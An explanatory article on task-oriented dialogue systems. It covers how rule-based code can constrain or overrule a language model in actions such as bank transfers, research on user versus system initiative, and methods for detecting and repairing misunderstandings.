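# What task-oriented dialogue systems teach about letting rules overrule a language model

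## What is a task-oriented dialogue system, and how can its code overrule a model?

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that completes a defined task for a user through conversation. It may book a flight, pay a bill, look up a bus time or help someone repair a printer, and it may run over the telephone, through a smart speaker or in a text window. In *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) distinguish these programs from chatbots, which imitate the longer, looser conversations people have with each other, but add that modern systems borrow from both. People judge a chatbot mostly by how well it converses, whereas they judge a task-oriented system by the result, such as whether they have a ticket for the right flight.

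Errors therefore do more harm in a task-oriented system than in a chat, where an odd sentence matters little. One misheard digit in a payment can send money to a stranger. Mishearing was also common for most of the field's history. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) put word error rates at that time at 15% to 30% in public places and cars.

Builders responded by surrounding the components whose output is a guess with rules that run as ordinary code. Those components used to be speech recognisers or statistical classifiers. Today they are often large language models (LLMs), neural networks that have learned from a vast body of text to produce language. The rules, which a person writes or a solver program works out, are called the symbolic layer, and they can decide in place of the model. Designers choose how much the code may decide, and they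 were making that choice decades before LLMs existed.

### One request through the pipeline

When a bank customer says "send $100 to John", the classic design passes the request through four components in turn. If the customer is on the telephone, a speech recogniser comes before them and a speech synthesiser after them. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes what each component does.

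Language understanding turns the customer's words into a small structured record of the domain (banking, as opposed to alarm clocks), the intent (send money) and the slots. A slot is a named piece of information that the task needs. "Send $100 to John" fills two slots, an amount of $100 and a recipient, John. The oldest method is a hand-written pattern that matches "send", "pay" or "transfer" followed by a sum and a name. Most later systems use a trained tagger, which labels every word as the beginning of a slot value, the inside of one, or neither. Here "$100" begins an amount, "John" begins a recipient, and "send" and "to" are neither. A dictionary lookup then turns the customer's wording into an entry that the bank's software can use.

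The state tracker receives that record, together with everything stored from earlier turns, and returns an updated dialogue state: the stored record of what the user wants and how far the task has got. Say the customer has two payees with that first name, John Abbott and John Mwangi. After one turn the state holds an amount of $100, a recipient still open between two people, no source account and no confirmation. If the customer's next words are "Abbott, from savings", those words alone amount to two fragments. The tracker puts them into the record where the $100 is already waiting. Churcher, Atwell and Souter (1997), in *Dialogue Management Systems*, name this as a reason to manage dialogue at all: people spread what they want over more than one sentence. (Some trackers store a belief state, a probability for each possible dialogue state, in place of one best guess.)

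The dialogue policy receives the state and returns the next action. Young and colleagues write this as

a_t = π(s_t)

where s_t is the state at turn t, a_t the system's action and π the policy. In conventional systems π is a flow chart that a designer has drawn. Early commercial policies were simpler still: ask questions until every slot is full, query the database, report back. For the transfer, the policy first returns a request for the recipient, later a request to confirm the details, and finally an instruction to the bank's payment software. The tracker and the policy together make up the dialogue manager, the component that keeps track of the conversation and chooses what the system does next.

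Language generation turns the chosen action into a sentence, such as "Do you mean John Abbott or John Mwangi?" It may fill in a template or use a trained model. Developers often train such a model on sentences with placeholders for names and numbers, and code inserts the real values into the model's output. The figure in "You are sending $100" then comes from the stored state, not the model.

Under this design, the policy receives named values instead of the customer's words, which makes rules easy to write. For example, "No transfer unless the customer has confirmed and the amount is within the balance" is a test on three fields. But any information without a field is lost. If the customer says "send $100 to John, but only if his rent hasn't gone through", and the system has no field for conditions, the first component drops the condition and the policy proceeds towards an unconditional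 payment.

### The script and the frame

The finite-state script is the simplest form of control. The designer writes down every state the conversation can be in, the question to ask in each one, and the state that follows each answer. A transfer script might ask for the amount, then the recipient, then the account, then a yes or no. A customer who opens with "send $100 to John" is still asked for the amount. *Dialog Systems Overview*, a Stanford lecture (Maas, 2025), describes such dialogue managers as quick to build for simple tasks but poor at large ones, since they ignore or misinterpret anything that is not a direct answer to the current question. However, fixed questions make recognition easier, because the recogniser has only a few likely answers to tell apart. The designer can also guarantee that no conversation reaches the payment without passing through the confirmation, by allowing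 no path in the script that skips it.

A frame makes the order of the conversation more flexible. It is a set of slots for one task, each with a type and usually a question, and the system asks only about the slots that are still empty. Daniel Bobrow and five colleagues at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre introduced the design in 1977 with GUS, the Genial Understander System, which played a travel agent for a client who wanted a simple return trip to one city in California. *Dialog system design. GUS and frame-based dialog systems. Alexa Skills Kit* (Maas, 2022) reproduces a conversation with it. The client's first sentence gave both a destination and a date, San Diego on May 28, and GUS did not ask for either again. When GUS asked what time he wanted to leave, the client instead said when he had to arrive, before 10 am, and GUS offered a flight arriving at 9.15. Slot types also had rules.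 A date in GUS was itself a small frame, in which the day had to be a whole number from 1 to 31 and the weekday had to come from a list of seven. Jurafsky and Martin describe the frame as the dominant industrial design for more than 30 years.

Commercial telephone systems combined the script with the frame. Their common language, VoiceXML, grew out of a 1995 AT&T project. W3C, the web's standards body, published the version that became an international standard, *Voice Extensible Markup Language (VoiceXML) Version 2.0* (2004). A VoiceXML application is a finite-state machine in which the caller is always in exactly one dialog, and each dialog determines the next. A dialog usually contains a form with fields, which work like slots. An interpreter loops over the fields. It selects the first field without a value, plays that field's prompt, listens for the phrases that the field's grammar allows,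 stores the result and runs any code the designer has attached.

That attached code could already overrule a statistical component. In the standard's example of a credit card form, the recogniser returns a string of digits and the code counts them. If the caller has chosen American Express and the string does not have 15 digits, the code erases the value, however confident the recogniser was, and the system asks again. At the end the system reads everything back and submits the order only if the caller says "yes", clearing the form if the answer is "no". W3C calls the form that goes through its questions once, in order, the simplest and most common type. O'Reilly's *Mixed initiative forms*, part of a handbook on the language, reports that almost all telephone voice applications then in production were computer-directed in this way.

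### What replaces the pipeline in an LLM agent

An LLM agent is a large language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools over many turns. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contrast agents with workflows, in which developers connect LLMs in patterns fixed beforehand. In an agent, they write, the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" (quoted in Willison, *Building effective agents*). Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* adds that an agent adapts to intermediate results as it goes.

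In an agent, an ordinary program repeatedly feeds a transcript to a language model. The transcript contains the developer's instructions, descriptions of the tools, every message from the customer, everything the model has produced and every tool result. At each step the model generates either a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments. When the model generates a tool call, the program runs the function, adds the result to the transcript and feeds the transcript to the model again.

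With "send $100 to John", the model might first call a tool that lists the customer's payees. Two Johns come back, and the model generates a question. The customer answers "Abbott, from savings", and the model generates a call to the transfer function with $100, John Abbott and the savings account as its arguments. Nothing in this loop has tagged any words or filled any slots. The transcript serves as the state and the model serves as the policy, so the formula becomes

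a_t = π(h_t)

with h_t for the transcript up to that point. The same model also does the understanding and the wording. The idea is not wholly new: Young and colleagues mention in passing that a policy could map a sequence of observations straight to an action, though their review concerns policies that work from a belief state.

The transcript now keeps the customer's condition about the rent, so the model can act on it. But the developer loses the fields that the old rules tested. There is no variable called "confirmed" unless somebody builds one. The developer can keep a separate record beside the transcript, or wait for the tool call, where the amount and the recipient reappear as named values. A limit on the amount is easy to enforce at that point, but a rule that the customer must have agreed is much harder, because the agreement is in the text of the conversation and "yeah, the usual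 one" may or may not count.

### Five grades of authority

Code and a model can divide a decision in several ways. The five below give the model less and less authority.

1. The model decides, and rules only advise. The bank's written instructions require the customer's agreement before any payment to a new payee, or a fraud-checking program adds a warning to the transcript. Either way the rule reaches the model as more text. If the model generates the transfer call regardless, the $100 goes to John.

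2. The model decides, and rules may veto. A veto is a rule's refusal of one action that the model has proposed. The model generates the call for $100, and before the call reaches the payment software, code compares the sum with the customer's daily limit, finds $60 left and returns a refusal. The model has to come up with something else, perhaps an offer to send $60. The rule can stop a payment, but it has no power to choose what happens instead.

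3. Rules list the permitted actions, and the model picks one. While two Johns are possible, the code permits a question about which John, a cancellation or a handover to an employee. The transfer is not on the list, so the model cannot select it. (With a learned policy, an action mask does this by setting the probability of every forbidden action to zero.) The shorter the list, the less the model decides, and with one entry left it decides nothing.

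4. The model only interprets, and code decides. The model turns "send $100 to John" into an intent and two slot values. A flow, which is a written sequence of steps and branches for one task, then takes over: it looks up the payee, asks which John, asks for the account, reads the details back and pays. A classic pipeline with a trained tagger and a flow chart belongs here. The model can still do damage. If it returns $1,000 for $100, the flow will carry the wrong figure through every step unless a check or the customer catches it.

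5. Code decides without the model. The customer presses 3 for payments, keys in 100 and picks John Abbott from a menu. Or a model has handled the whole conversation up to the read-back, the customer has wandered off, and after ten minutes a timer cancels the transfer without consulting the model.

Each grade applies to a single decision, so one product can mix several. The same bank could let the model phrase its greeting freely, give it a list of permitted questions, and leave releasing the money to code. Maas describes one such mixture, a state machine with a separate LLM prompt in each state. Code determines which stage of the call comes next, and the model has some freedom within each stage.

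A model's judgment is advisory if another component or a person may set it aside, however good the judgment is. Suppose a model picks the right John 99 times in 100 from the customer's past payments, but the flow asks the customer anyway. The model's pick is still advisory. A rule can be cruder than the model and still be final. For example, a rule that blocks every payment above $5,000 after midnight will eventually stop someone from paying an emergency vet. A bank might reasonably keep that rule because its staff can state in advance exactly which payments it will block, whereas they cannot predict the model's picks with the same certainty.

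Rules can also be advisory, sometimes unintentionally. If a developer puts the daily limit only in the model's instructions, the model's output determines whether the limit is applied, however forcefully the instruction is worded.

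## Who should lead, the user or the system?

Builders of dialogue systems had to decide how far a system should overrule its user about what to discuss next long before they had language models to overrule. *Conversation and its Structure* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes three arrangements. Under system initiative, the program asks a question and the user can do nothing else until they answer it, as in most of the VoiceXML telephone forms. Under user initiative, the user makes requests and the program only responds, like a simple search engine. Under mixed initiative, the lead passes back and forth, as it normally does between people.

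But builders have used "mixed initiative" for different designs. In one of the systems below, callers may say almost anything at any time, while in another the system always steers the conversation but never offers guidance on the task. These designs are hard to compare if we treat "the lead" as a single thing.

### Two kinds of lead

*Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (Chu-Carroll and Brown, 1997) distinguishes task initiative from dialogue initiative. Task initiative is the lead in deciding how the task will be done, which a speaker takes by proposing actions. Dialogue initiative is the lead in deciding what the conversation is about at a given moment.

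Their example is a student who wants to take a course in natural language processing (NLP) to meet a seminar requirement, and who asks an adviser who is teaching it. The adviser could give any of three replies:

- Dr. Smith is teaching it. The adviser has simply answered, and the student keeps both kinds of initiative.
- The student can't take NLP, because they haven't taken the AI course that it requires. The adviser has now taken the dialogue initiative, since the conversation has turned to the missing prerequisite. But it is still up to the student to find another plan.
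- The student can't take NLP for that reason, and should take distributed programming instead and sit in on NLP as a listener. The adviser has taken the task initiative as well.

A theory with only one kind of initiative can't distinguish the last two replies, because the adviser takes over the conversation in both. Under Chu-Carroll and Brown's definitions, a speaker who takes the task initiative always takes the dialogue initiative too, because proposing an action also makes that proposal the current subject. But a speaker can take the dialogue initiative alone, as the adviser does in the second reply.

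To find out how often the two differ, they labelled 1,042 turns from TRAINS91, a collection of conversations in which two people plan rail freight together. One person plays a manager with goods to move, and the other plays a computer system that has detailed information about the railway.

| | Manager leads the task | System leads the task |
|---|---|---|
| Manager leads the conversation | 727 turns (69.8%) | 4 turns (0.4%) |
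| System leads the conversation | 274 turns (26.3%) | 37 turns (3.5%) |

Different people held the two kinds of initiative in about a quarter of the turns. In nearly all of those turns, the system led the conversation while the manager led the task. In a typical case, the manager proposes sending a boxcar through Dansville, and the system objects that another engine is already using that track.

The labels are less reliable than the counts suggest. When three people labelled the same tenth of the conversations, their agreement was 0.69 for dialogue initiative and 0.57 for task initiative, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By the usual standard in the field, the second figure is too low to rely on. Chu-Carroll and Brown argue that this measure is misleading when one answer is far more common than the other, as it is here. Other researchers also defined the two kinds of initiative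 differently. Core, Moore and Zinn (2001), in *Initiative Management for Tutorial Dialogue*, found no general agreement on what the terms mean. For teaching, they added a third kind, pedagogical initiative, because a tutor may interrupt to correct a misconception unrelated to the exercise.

### Predicting who leads next

A system that shares the lead needs to tell when to take over and when to step back. Chu-Carroll and Brown looked for cues in what the last speaker said and sorted eight types into three classes by the knowledge needed to spot them. Explicit cues are open requests, such as "Any suggestions?" or "Let me handle this one." Discourse cues are visible in the form of the conversation: a silence at the end of a turn, an utterance that adds nothing new, a question, or the completion of something the other person asked for. The listener spots analytical cues by checking a proposal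 against what they know and finding it invalid, ambiguous or worse than an alternative.

Each cue shifts the balance of evidence about who will lead the next turn. The researchers combined this evidence using Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of reasoning under uncertainty that allows some of the weight to stay unassigned. If a cue gives no evidence about the next leader, ordinary probability would have to represent it as 50-50, the same as equal evidence for both sides. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes the two cases by leaving all of that cue's weight unassigned.

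Suppose the current evidence puts 0.6 on the speaker and leaves 0.4 unassigned, and a new cue puts 0.5 on the hearer and leaves 0.5 unassigned. The rule multiplies every part of the first by every part of the second:

- speaker with unassigned: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which goes to the speaker
- unassigned with hearer: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, which goes to the hearer
- unassigned with unassigned: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, which stays unassigned
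- speaker with hearer: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, a contradiction, which the rule throws away

That leaves 0.70. Dividing each remaining value by 0.70 brings the total back to 1 and gives about 0.43 for the speaker, 0.29 for the hearer and 0.29 unassigned. The speaker is still ahead, but by much less than before.

Chu-Carroll and Brown's own model is a little simpler, because it always divides the current evidence fully between the two parties, and only the cues leave weight unassigned. A cue for the hearer then only shrinks the speaker's share before the rescaling. They learned the strength of each cue from the labelled conversations. Every cue started with no effect. When the model predicted the wrong leader, training moved some of the cue's unassigned weight to the person who had led, unless the cue had enough credit from earlier correct predictions.

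On conversations held back from training, the model predicted the holder of the task initiative in 99.1% of turns and the holder of the dialogue initiative in 87.8%. The manager led the task almost throughout, so always predicting that the task initiative would not change hands was right 96.8% of the time. For dialogue initiative, the same guess was right 74.9% of the time. The cues therefore added about 2 points for task initiative and 13 for dialogue initiative. The model was also weak where predictions would be most useful for deciding whether a system should step in. It missed six of the 11 changes in task initiative that followed a faulty or ambiguous proposal.

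### What happened when people called

Around 2000, several groups tested whether callers are better off when the system shares the lead with them, which is a separate question from predicting how two people share a conversation.

*Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent* (Walker, Hindle and colleagues, 1997) compares two versions of Elvis, a program that read people their email over the telephone. The system-led version asked callers for one word at a time. They chose whether to have messages read or summarised, then whether to select them by content or position, then whether to select by sender or subject, and finally named the sender. The mixed-initiative version gave a short greeting and waited, so a caller could say "Read me my messages from Kim" straight away. Six people used each version for three tasks in a row.

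Callers to the mixed-initiative version needed fewer turns, 15.3 against 21.9. But the program recognized their speech much less accurately, scoring 0.72 against 0.90, because it had to handle many more possible sentences. Callers also fell silent more often, so the program had to prompt them 4.2 times per call instead of 0.9. Neither version was significantly better on task success, total time or overall satisfaction.

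Walker and colleagues had expected the system-led version to suit beginners and the mixed version to overtake it with practice. Practice did help callers to the mixed version. Their average rating of how often they had known what they could say rose from 2.3 out of 5 after the first task to 3.7 after the third, and their recognition score rose from 0.69 to 0.80. But the mixed version had not overtaken the system-led one by the third task. The researchers thought it probably would with more experience, which is a reasonable guess, though six people and three calls are not much to extrapolate from.

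If some callers do better when they lead and others do better when the system leads, callers could choose for themselves. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* (Litman and Pan, 1999) tested this with TOOT, a system that looked up train times. Twenty people new to spoken dialogue systems each made four calls. Half could say "change strategy" at any point and choose who should lead and how much the system should check what it had heard. The other half kept the settings they were given. Callers who could change the settings found the right train in 80% of calls, compared with 55% for the others.

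The benefit of being able to switch depended on which version callers started with. Among those who started with a user-led system that checked nothing, recognition was 76% with the option to switch and 58% without it. Among those who started with a system-led version that checked everything, recognition was slightly lower with the option, at 83% against 88%. Still, this second group was no less willing to use TOOT again, and Litman and Pan suspect that people will accept a small loss in exchange for a sense of control.

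*Predicting and Adapting to Poor Speech Recognition in a Spoken Dialogue System* (Litman and Pan, 2000) describes the next version of TOOT, which did the switching itself. Every call started with the user in the lead. After the caller's first four utterances, a rule checked the recogniser's confidence in each. If more than 3% of them had probably been misrecognised, the system moved one step towards taking charge and double-checking. One utterance out of four is 25%, so in practice a single suspect one was enough. The rule could apply again later in the call, but it could not return the lead to the user.

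Twelve people made 48 calls, half with the self-adjusting version. The average success score, with half marks for getting one of the two requested times right, was 65% with the adjustment and 23% without it. That is a large effect from a very crude rule, but the version that scored 23% was easy to beat. Litman and Pan report in a footnote that in the earlier experiment, a system that always led and always checked did as well as the user-led version whose callers could change the settings. TOOT also changed the lead and the checking together, so neither experiment shows how much of the gain came from who was leading.

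MIMIC, a telephone guide to cinema times, better isolates the question of who leads. Chu-Carroll, in *MIMIC* (2000), put the Dempster-Shafer model into a working system, using only cues that software could detect. In one call, the evidence for who should lead the task started at 0.3 for the system and 0.7 for the caller. The caller asked when *Analyze This* was playing in Montclair, a town with two cinemas. An ambiguous request counts 0.35 towards the system leading the task, so the balance moved to 0.4 against 0.6. Because the caller was still ahead, MIMIC only asked which theatre they wanted. The caller answered "Montclair", which was still ambiguous and added no new information. These two cues raised the system's figure to 0.62, so it took the task initiative and read out the names of both cinemas. Later the caller asked a complete question without prompting, and MIMIC handed the lead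 back.

*Evaluating Automatic Dialogue Strategy Adaptation for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Chu-Carroll and Nickerson, 2000) compared MIMIC with two altered copies. One copy always led both the conversation and the task, while the other always led only the conversation. Each comparison had eight users, who did the same tasks with MIMIC and the altered copy about two days apart.

| | MIMIC | Always led both | MIMIC | Never led the task |
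|---|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 10.3 | 13.6 | 10.3 | 14.3 |
| Time in seconds | 229.5 | 277.5 | 200.6 | 246.4 |
| Silences that timed out | 12.5% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 15.6% |
| Satisfaction | 21.9 of 40 | 19.8 of 40 | 29.5 of 45 | 24.4 of 45 |

MIMIC was quicker than both copies, and people liked it more. Its one disadvantage was that callers fell silent more often than with the version that always told them what to say. Almost everyone completed every task with every version, so we can't tell from the experiments whether sharing the lead helps people succeed at difficult tasks. Also, most of the users were computer scientists, engineers or linguists.

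Callers volunteered extra information an average of five times per task with the system that always led, compared with 1.8 times with MIMIC. Part of this difference arises because narrow questions are easier to over-answer. But callers kept volunteering information even though the first system never let them lead, and Chu-Carroll and Nickerson conclude that callers expected it to.

### Could rules lead the task while a model leads the conversation?

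These experiments all divide the lead between a system and its user. An LLM agent also needs to divide it between its code and its model, and the 1997 distinction suggests giving the task initiative to rules and the dialogue initiative to the model. In the bank's case, code would determine that a transfer needs a payee, then an account, then the customer's agreement. The model would answer a question about fees, explain why the bank needs a piece of information, and choose a good moment to return to the payee.

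The old experiments support this only in part. Much of the case for letting the system lead was that it made speech recognition easier, which doesn't matter when a customer types to an LLM agent. A bank would want its rules to lead so that it could control what happens to the money. But the experiments still show that the two kinds of initiative can lie with different parties for long stretches without disrupting the conversation, as they did in a quarter of the TRAINS91 turns. A designer can also handle who leads separately from what the system is trying to do, as in MIMIC. One module chose the goal, such as getting the name of a cinema, and another worked out who was leading, which determined whether MIMIC merely asked for the name or offered a list.

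*Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) describes a training program for children's helpline volunteers that comes closer to the proposal. A trainee counsels a simulated nine-year-old whom other children are bullying. An LLM matches the trainee's message to a known type of question. Hand-written rules then update a record of what the child believes and wants, and select four sample replies for the LLM to imitate in its answer. If no type matches, the LLM replies freely. The 37 people who tried both this version and a purely rule-based one found the LLM version more believable.

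For most of the conversation, though, this program's rules choose the subject of the reply as well as the course of the session, so the model has hardly any dialogue initiative. It leads only when no rule matches. The comparison was also with rules alone, so it can't show what the rules add to a model. *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (2024) makes that comparison for therapy chatbots: models that followed experts' scripts did better than both a rule-based chatbot and an unguided model. But those scripts reached the models through training or prompts, as advice that no code enforced. In *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026), code makes the decision. An LLM turns what people say into evidence, and an explicit planner uses it to allocate tasks among several agents.

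The definitions create a problem for the proposal. If whoever takes the task initiative also takes the dialogue initiative, the rules can't start a new step without changing the subject. When the code requires the customer to confirm $100 to John Abbott, the conversation turns to that confirmation, whatever the model was discussing. In TRAINS91, the system led the task in 41 turns and led the conversation in 37 of them. The model can therefore have the dialogue initiative only between the rules' interventions.

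The model also can no longer give the adviser's third reply. When the customer has only $60 left of the daily limit, the model can explain the problem, which takes only dialogue initiative. But it can't suggest sending $60 today and $40 tomorrow, because under this division only the rules can propose actions. Unless somebody has written a rule for splitting payments, the customer is told about the problem but isn't offered a solution. A developer could let the model make proposals that the code or a person must approve, but then the model would share the task initiative.

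Developers also can't assume that a model will use the initiative well. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen-2.5-7b, almost never asked a clarifying question or declined to answer unless its training rewarded it for doing so. Larger models are more capable, but Jurafsky and Martin still find that LLM systems often shift the lead between user and system unnaturally. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) warns that a badly timed intervention can derail the user, while too much deference can stall the work.

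If the code leads the task, the customer can't, and evidence from MIMIC suggests that many customers would resist this. Callers kept volunteering information to the version of the system that always led. A customer who is asked one question might reply, "Abbott, from savings, and make it Friday," which also answers two questions the code hasn't asked yet. Rules that lead the task need to accept all three answers at once. Otherwise, the customer will still be filling in a rigid form, however well the model converses.

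The boundary between the rules and the model would be more workable if it depended on named actions rather than on who is "leading", which three trained people could not reliably agree on. It is easier for code to test whether the model has called the transfer function than whether a sentence has taken the task initiative.

The bank's code may not need to estimate the dialogue initiative either. Strayer and Heeman, in *Reconciling Initiative and Discourse Structure* (2001), argue that the lead belongs to whoever opened the current segment of the conversation. In the three TRAINS conversations they studied, the other person sometimes contributed something substantial partway through a segment. When someone then took the lead in the same segment, it was the person who had opened it in 14 of 17 cases. The sample is tiny and one person did all the labelling. But if they are right, the bank's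 code could let the model and the customer talk about fees for any length of time, provided it remembers which question was open when they started.

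## How does a system notice a misunderstanding and repair it?

A dialogue system can fail to understand a customer in two ways. In a non-understanding, it has no interpretation of what the customer said, as when a lorry goes past and the recogniser returns nothing usable. In a misunderstanding, the system stores a wrong interpretation as if it were right, such as recording $50 when the customer says "fifteen dollars".

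Non-understandings are easy to notice because the result is empty. A misunderstanding looks just like a success, because the amount field holds a number within the balance and every rule that checks it passes. Only indirect signs can reveal the mistake, and without them it may never be noticed. The recogniser may have given the value a low confidence score, the customer may object, or something the customer says later may not fit. *Miscommunication and error handling*, a thesis chapter on spoken dialogue, gives an example of the last sign. A walker reports being on Blackberry Street, turns left as instructed and then reports being on Cranberry Street, so the guide asks whether the earlier street was in fact Blueberry Street.

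Misunderstandings also do more damage. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, studied RoomLine, a telephone system for booking conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. They modelled how the chance of a successful booking fell as errors took up more of a call, and found that misunderstandings reduced it 2.24 times as much as non-understandings did. Callers who noticed a mistake could not always fix it, because RoomLine could not handle complaints such as "You got the wrong day!"

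Builders can reduce misunderstandings by accepting more non-understandings. RoomLine did this by discarding any interpretation whose confidence score fell below a set threshold, but about 40% of the interpretations it discarded were correct.

### Grounding

People mishear each other too, and they have a routine for catching it. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) describes this routine using recordings of everyday conversation. In one, a man asks how much time off Norman gets. The other man says "pardon", hears the question again, says "oh" and answers "only Friday and Monday". If he had answered "about six hundred pounds a month", the first man would have known that his question had been misunderstood. The first man can't be sure the other has understood his question until he hears a fitting answer.

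Clark and Schaefer use the term "grounding" for the work two speakers do to establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes. One speaker presents something, and the other accepts it by giving positive evidence of having understood, such as continued attention, a relevant next remark, an "uh huh", a paraphrase or a repetition of the speaker's words. In Clark and Schaefer's account, a lack of complaints isn't enough. An "uh huh" is weak evidence because it only claims understanding, whereas a repetition shows what the listener heard.

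The dialogue researcher David Traum objected that this process would never end, because if "uh huh" is itself a contribution to the conversation, it also needs to be acknowledged, and so does that acknowledgement. *Miscommunication and error handling* suggests a compromise in which speakers sometimes need positive evidence of understanding and sometimes accept the lack of an objection, depending on how unsure they are, how serious a mistake would be and how much effort the evidence takes.

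Dialogue systems can confirm a value explicitly, by asking "Did you say $100?" and keeping the value only if the customer agrees. They can also confirm it implicitly, by repeating it in the next prompt, "Which account should the $100 come from?", and keeping it unless the customer objects. Implicit confirmation saves a turn but relies on the customer to catch the error. Skantze (2007) reports in *Making grounding decisions* that users of Higgins, a Swedish system that gave walking directions, failed to correct 82% of the wrong values it repeated to them. Higgins repeated them as bare fragments with crude intonation, which may explain part of that figure. Explicit questions failed too, as users didn't confirm a third of the correct values. But a failed explicit question usually just lengthens the conversation, whereas a failed implicit one leaves a wrong value in the record.

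### When to accept, confirm or ask again

Suppose that acting on a wrong value costs 20, a confirming question costs 1 and asking for the value again costs 2. These numbers are only illustrative. If p is the probability that the value is right, the expected costs are:

- accept the value: 20(1 − p)
- confirm it: 1 + 2(1 − p), because the system always pays for the question and must also ask again if the value is wrong
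- ask again: 2

Accepting has a lower expected loss than confirming when 20(1 − p) < 1 + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to 18(1 − p) < 1, or p above 0.944. Confirming has a lower expected loss than asking again when 1 + 2(1 − p) < 2, or p above 0.5. The system should therefore accept the value when p is above 0.944, confirm it when p is between 0.5 and 0.944, and ask again when p is below 0.5.

If the penalty for a wrong action is 200, the first comparison becomes 198(1 − p) < 1, and the upper threshold rises to about 0.995. The lower threshold stays at 0.5 because neither option it separates involves acting on an unchecked value. A rule like this determines, for each value, whether the system treats the recogniser's judgment as final or advisory.

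Skantze estimated the costs from real conversations with Higgins, counting the syllables that the user and the system spoke. Setting off for a wrong destination cost 261.6 syllables on average. Skantze also allowed for the risk that users ignore a confirmation. The formulas give these thresholds for three things a user might say:

| What the system heard | Cost if wrong, in syllables | Ask again | Confirm explicitly | Confirm implicitly | Accept |
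|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can see a mailbox" | 76 | below 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.76 | 0.76 to 0.83 | above 0.83 |
| "I can see a two storey building" | 11 | below 0.71 | never | never | above 0.71 |
| "I want to go to an ATM" | 262 | below 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.96 | never | above 0.96 |

The number of storeys is never worth asking about, because it rules out only 12% of the places where the user might be. A mailbox rules out 78%, so even when the system is unsure it heard "mailbox" correctly, it should check with the user before discarding the answer. Implicit confirmation is never the best choice for the destination, where mistakes are serious, because users miss so many errors.

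Skantze collected the data while Higgins used hand-set thresholds. New thresholds would change how people and the system behave, so a builder would have to measure the costs again and repeat the calculation.

### Keeping error handling out of the task

With RavenClaw, a framework for building dialogue managers, designers don't have to write these checks into every step of every task. As Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) explain in *Error Handling in the RavenClaw Dialog Management Framework*, the developer of a particular system writes only a tree of the task. RoomLine's tree has parts for getting the date and times, querying the database and discussing the results. The same engine runs every system's tree by putting its parts on a stack and executing whichever is on top.

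The engine also attaches a small decision process to every slot and every question. The process on a slot checks for misunderstandings of that slot and can choose explicit confirmation, implicit confirmation, rejection or no action. The process on a question handles non-understandings of the answer and can have the system ask the user to repeat it, suggest things the user could say or move on, among other strategies. After each user turn, all the processes submit their choices to a gate, which queues them so that the system carries out one at a time.

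For example, a caller wants a room at 10 a.m. and the recogniser's confidence in that time is 0.76. The process on the start time records a 0.76 chance that the value is right and, with the illustrative costs above, would choose to confirm it. The engine then puts a ready-made confirmation routine, which isn't part of the author's tree, on top of the stack. The routine asks its question, updates the confidence score based on the answer and comes off the stack, and the task resumes where it stopped.

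The author still had to choose a policy for each slot and question and write the wording of the confirmations. A team of six students who had never used RavenClaw built a message-delivery system this way without major problems. Authors could also adapt the policy to the callers. RoomLine, which served people on campus, had an "optimistic" policy. Let's Go, a bus information line for the public in Pittsburgh, explicitly confirmed every value. Its developers also added a strategy that asked callers to move somewhere quieter, because so many called from noisy places. The author still had to handle errors in the task itself, such as a failed database query.

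This separation would also suit an LLM agent. If the confirmation rule is defined outside the task, it covers every slot by default, including one that a developer adds later without thinking about errors.

### Asking for a repeat, or moving on

In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, Bohus and Rudnicky compared RoomLine's ten strategies for handling non-understandings. Forty-six participants, 12 of them non-native speakers of English, each tried to make up to ten bookings. For half of the participants, the system chose a strategy at random after each non-understanding. A strategy counted as successful if the system correctly understood what the caller said next.

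| Strategy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Move on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Explain the state of the booking and suggest answers | 58.5% |
| Briefly suggest answers | 56.5% |
| Repeat the question | 49.2% |
| Explain the question and suggest answers | 48.6% |
| Ask the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Repeat the question in more detail | 37.7% |
| Say only that it may not have understood | 35.7% |
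| Ask the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stay silent | 31.2% |

The differences among the top three are not statistically significant, but all three did better than asking the caller to repeat themselves. To move on, RoomLine would stop asking whether the caller wanted a small or large room and offer a particular room instead. Bohus and Rudnicky think this worked because one error makes another more likely. Callers get frustrated and speak in ways that are harder to recognise, and a new question breaks this cycle.

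For the other half of the callers, Bohus listened to the calls and had one or two seconds to choose each strategy. Non-native speakers completed 57.4% of their bookings, compared with 31.6% under random choice, while native speakers completed 85.2% either way. Asking for a repeat succeeded 53.0% of the time, up from 33.7%, so using it at the wrong moments had caused much of its poor record. Asking for a repeat makes sense after a door has slammed, but not when the caller has used a phrase outside the system's grammar.

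The experiment shows that a better policy exists, but it doesn't show that software can find one, because Bohus could hear the callers' actual words. More encouragingly, Bohus (2007) later reported in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* that a deployed system learned a more effective policy by estimating each strategy's chance of success as the calls came in.

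In *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies* (2003), Skantze had eight people each guide a partner around a simulated campus, without giving them a list of strategies for handling errors. These operators couldn't hear their partners and could only read a speech recogniser's output, which had a word error rate of about 42%. When they couldn't make sense of it, they carried on with the directions, said they hadn't understood, or asked something like "Do you see a wooden house in front of you?" Only the questions made the partner's next utterance easier to understand. Partners felt less successful the more often an operator admitted to not understanding, but the number of non-understandings made no difference by itself.

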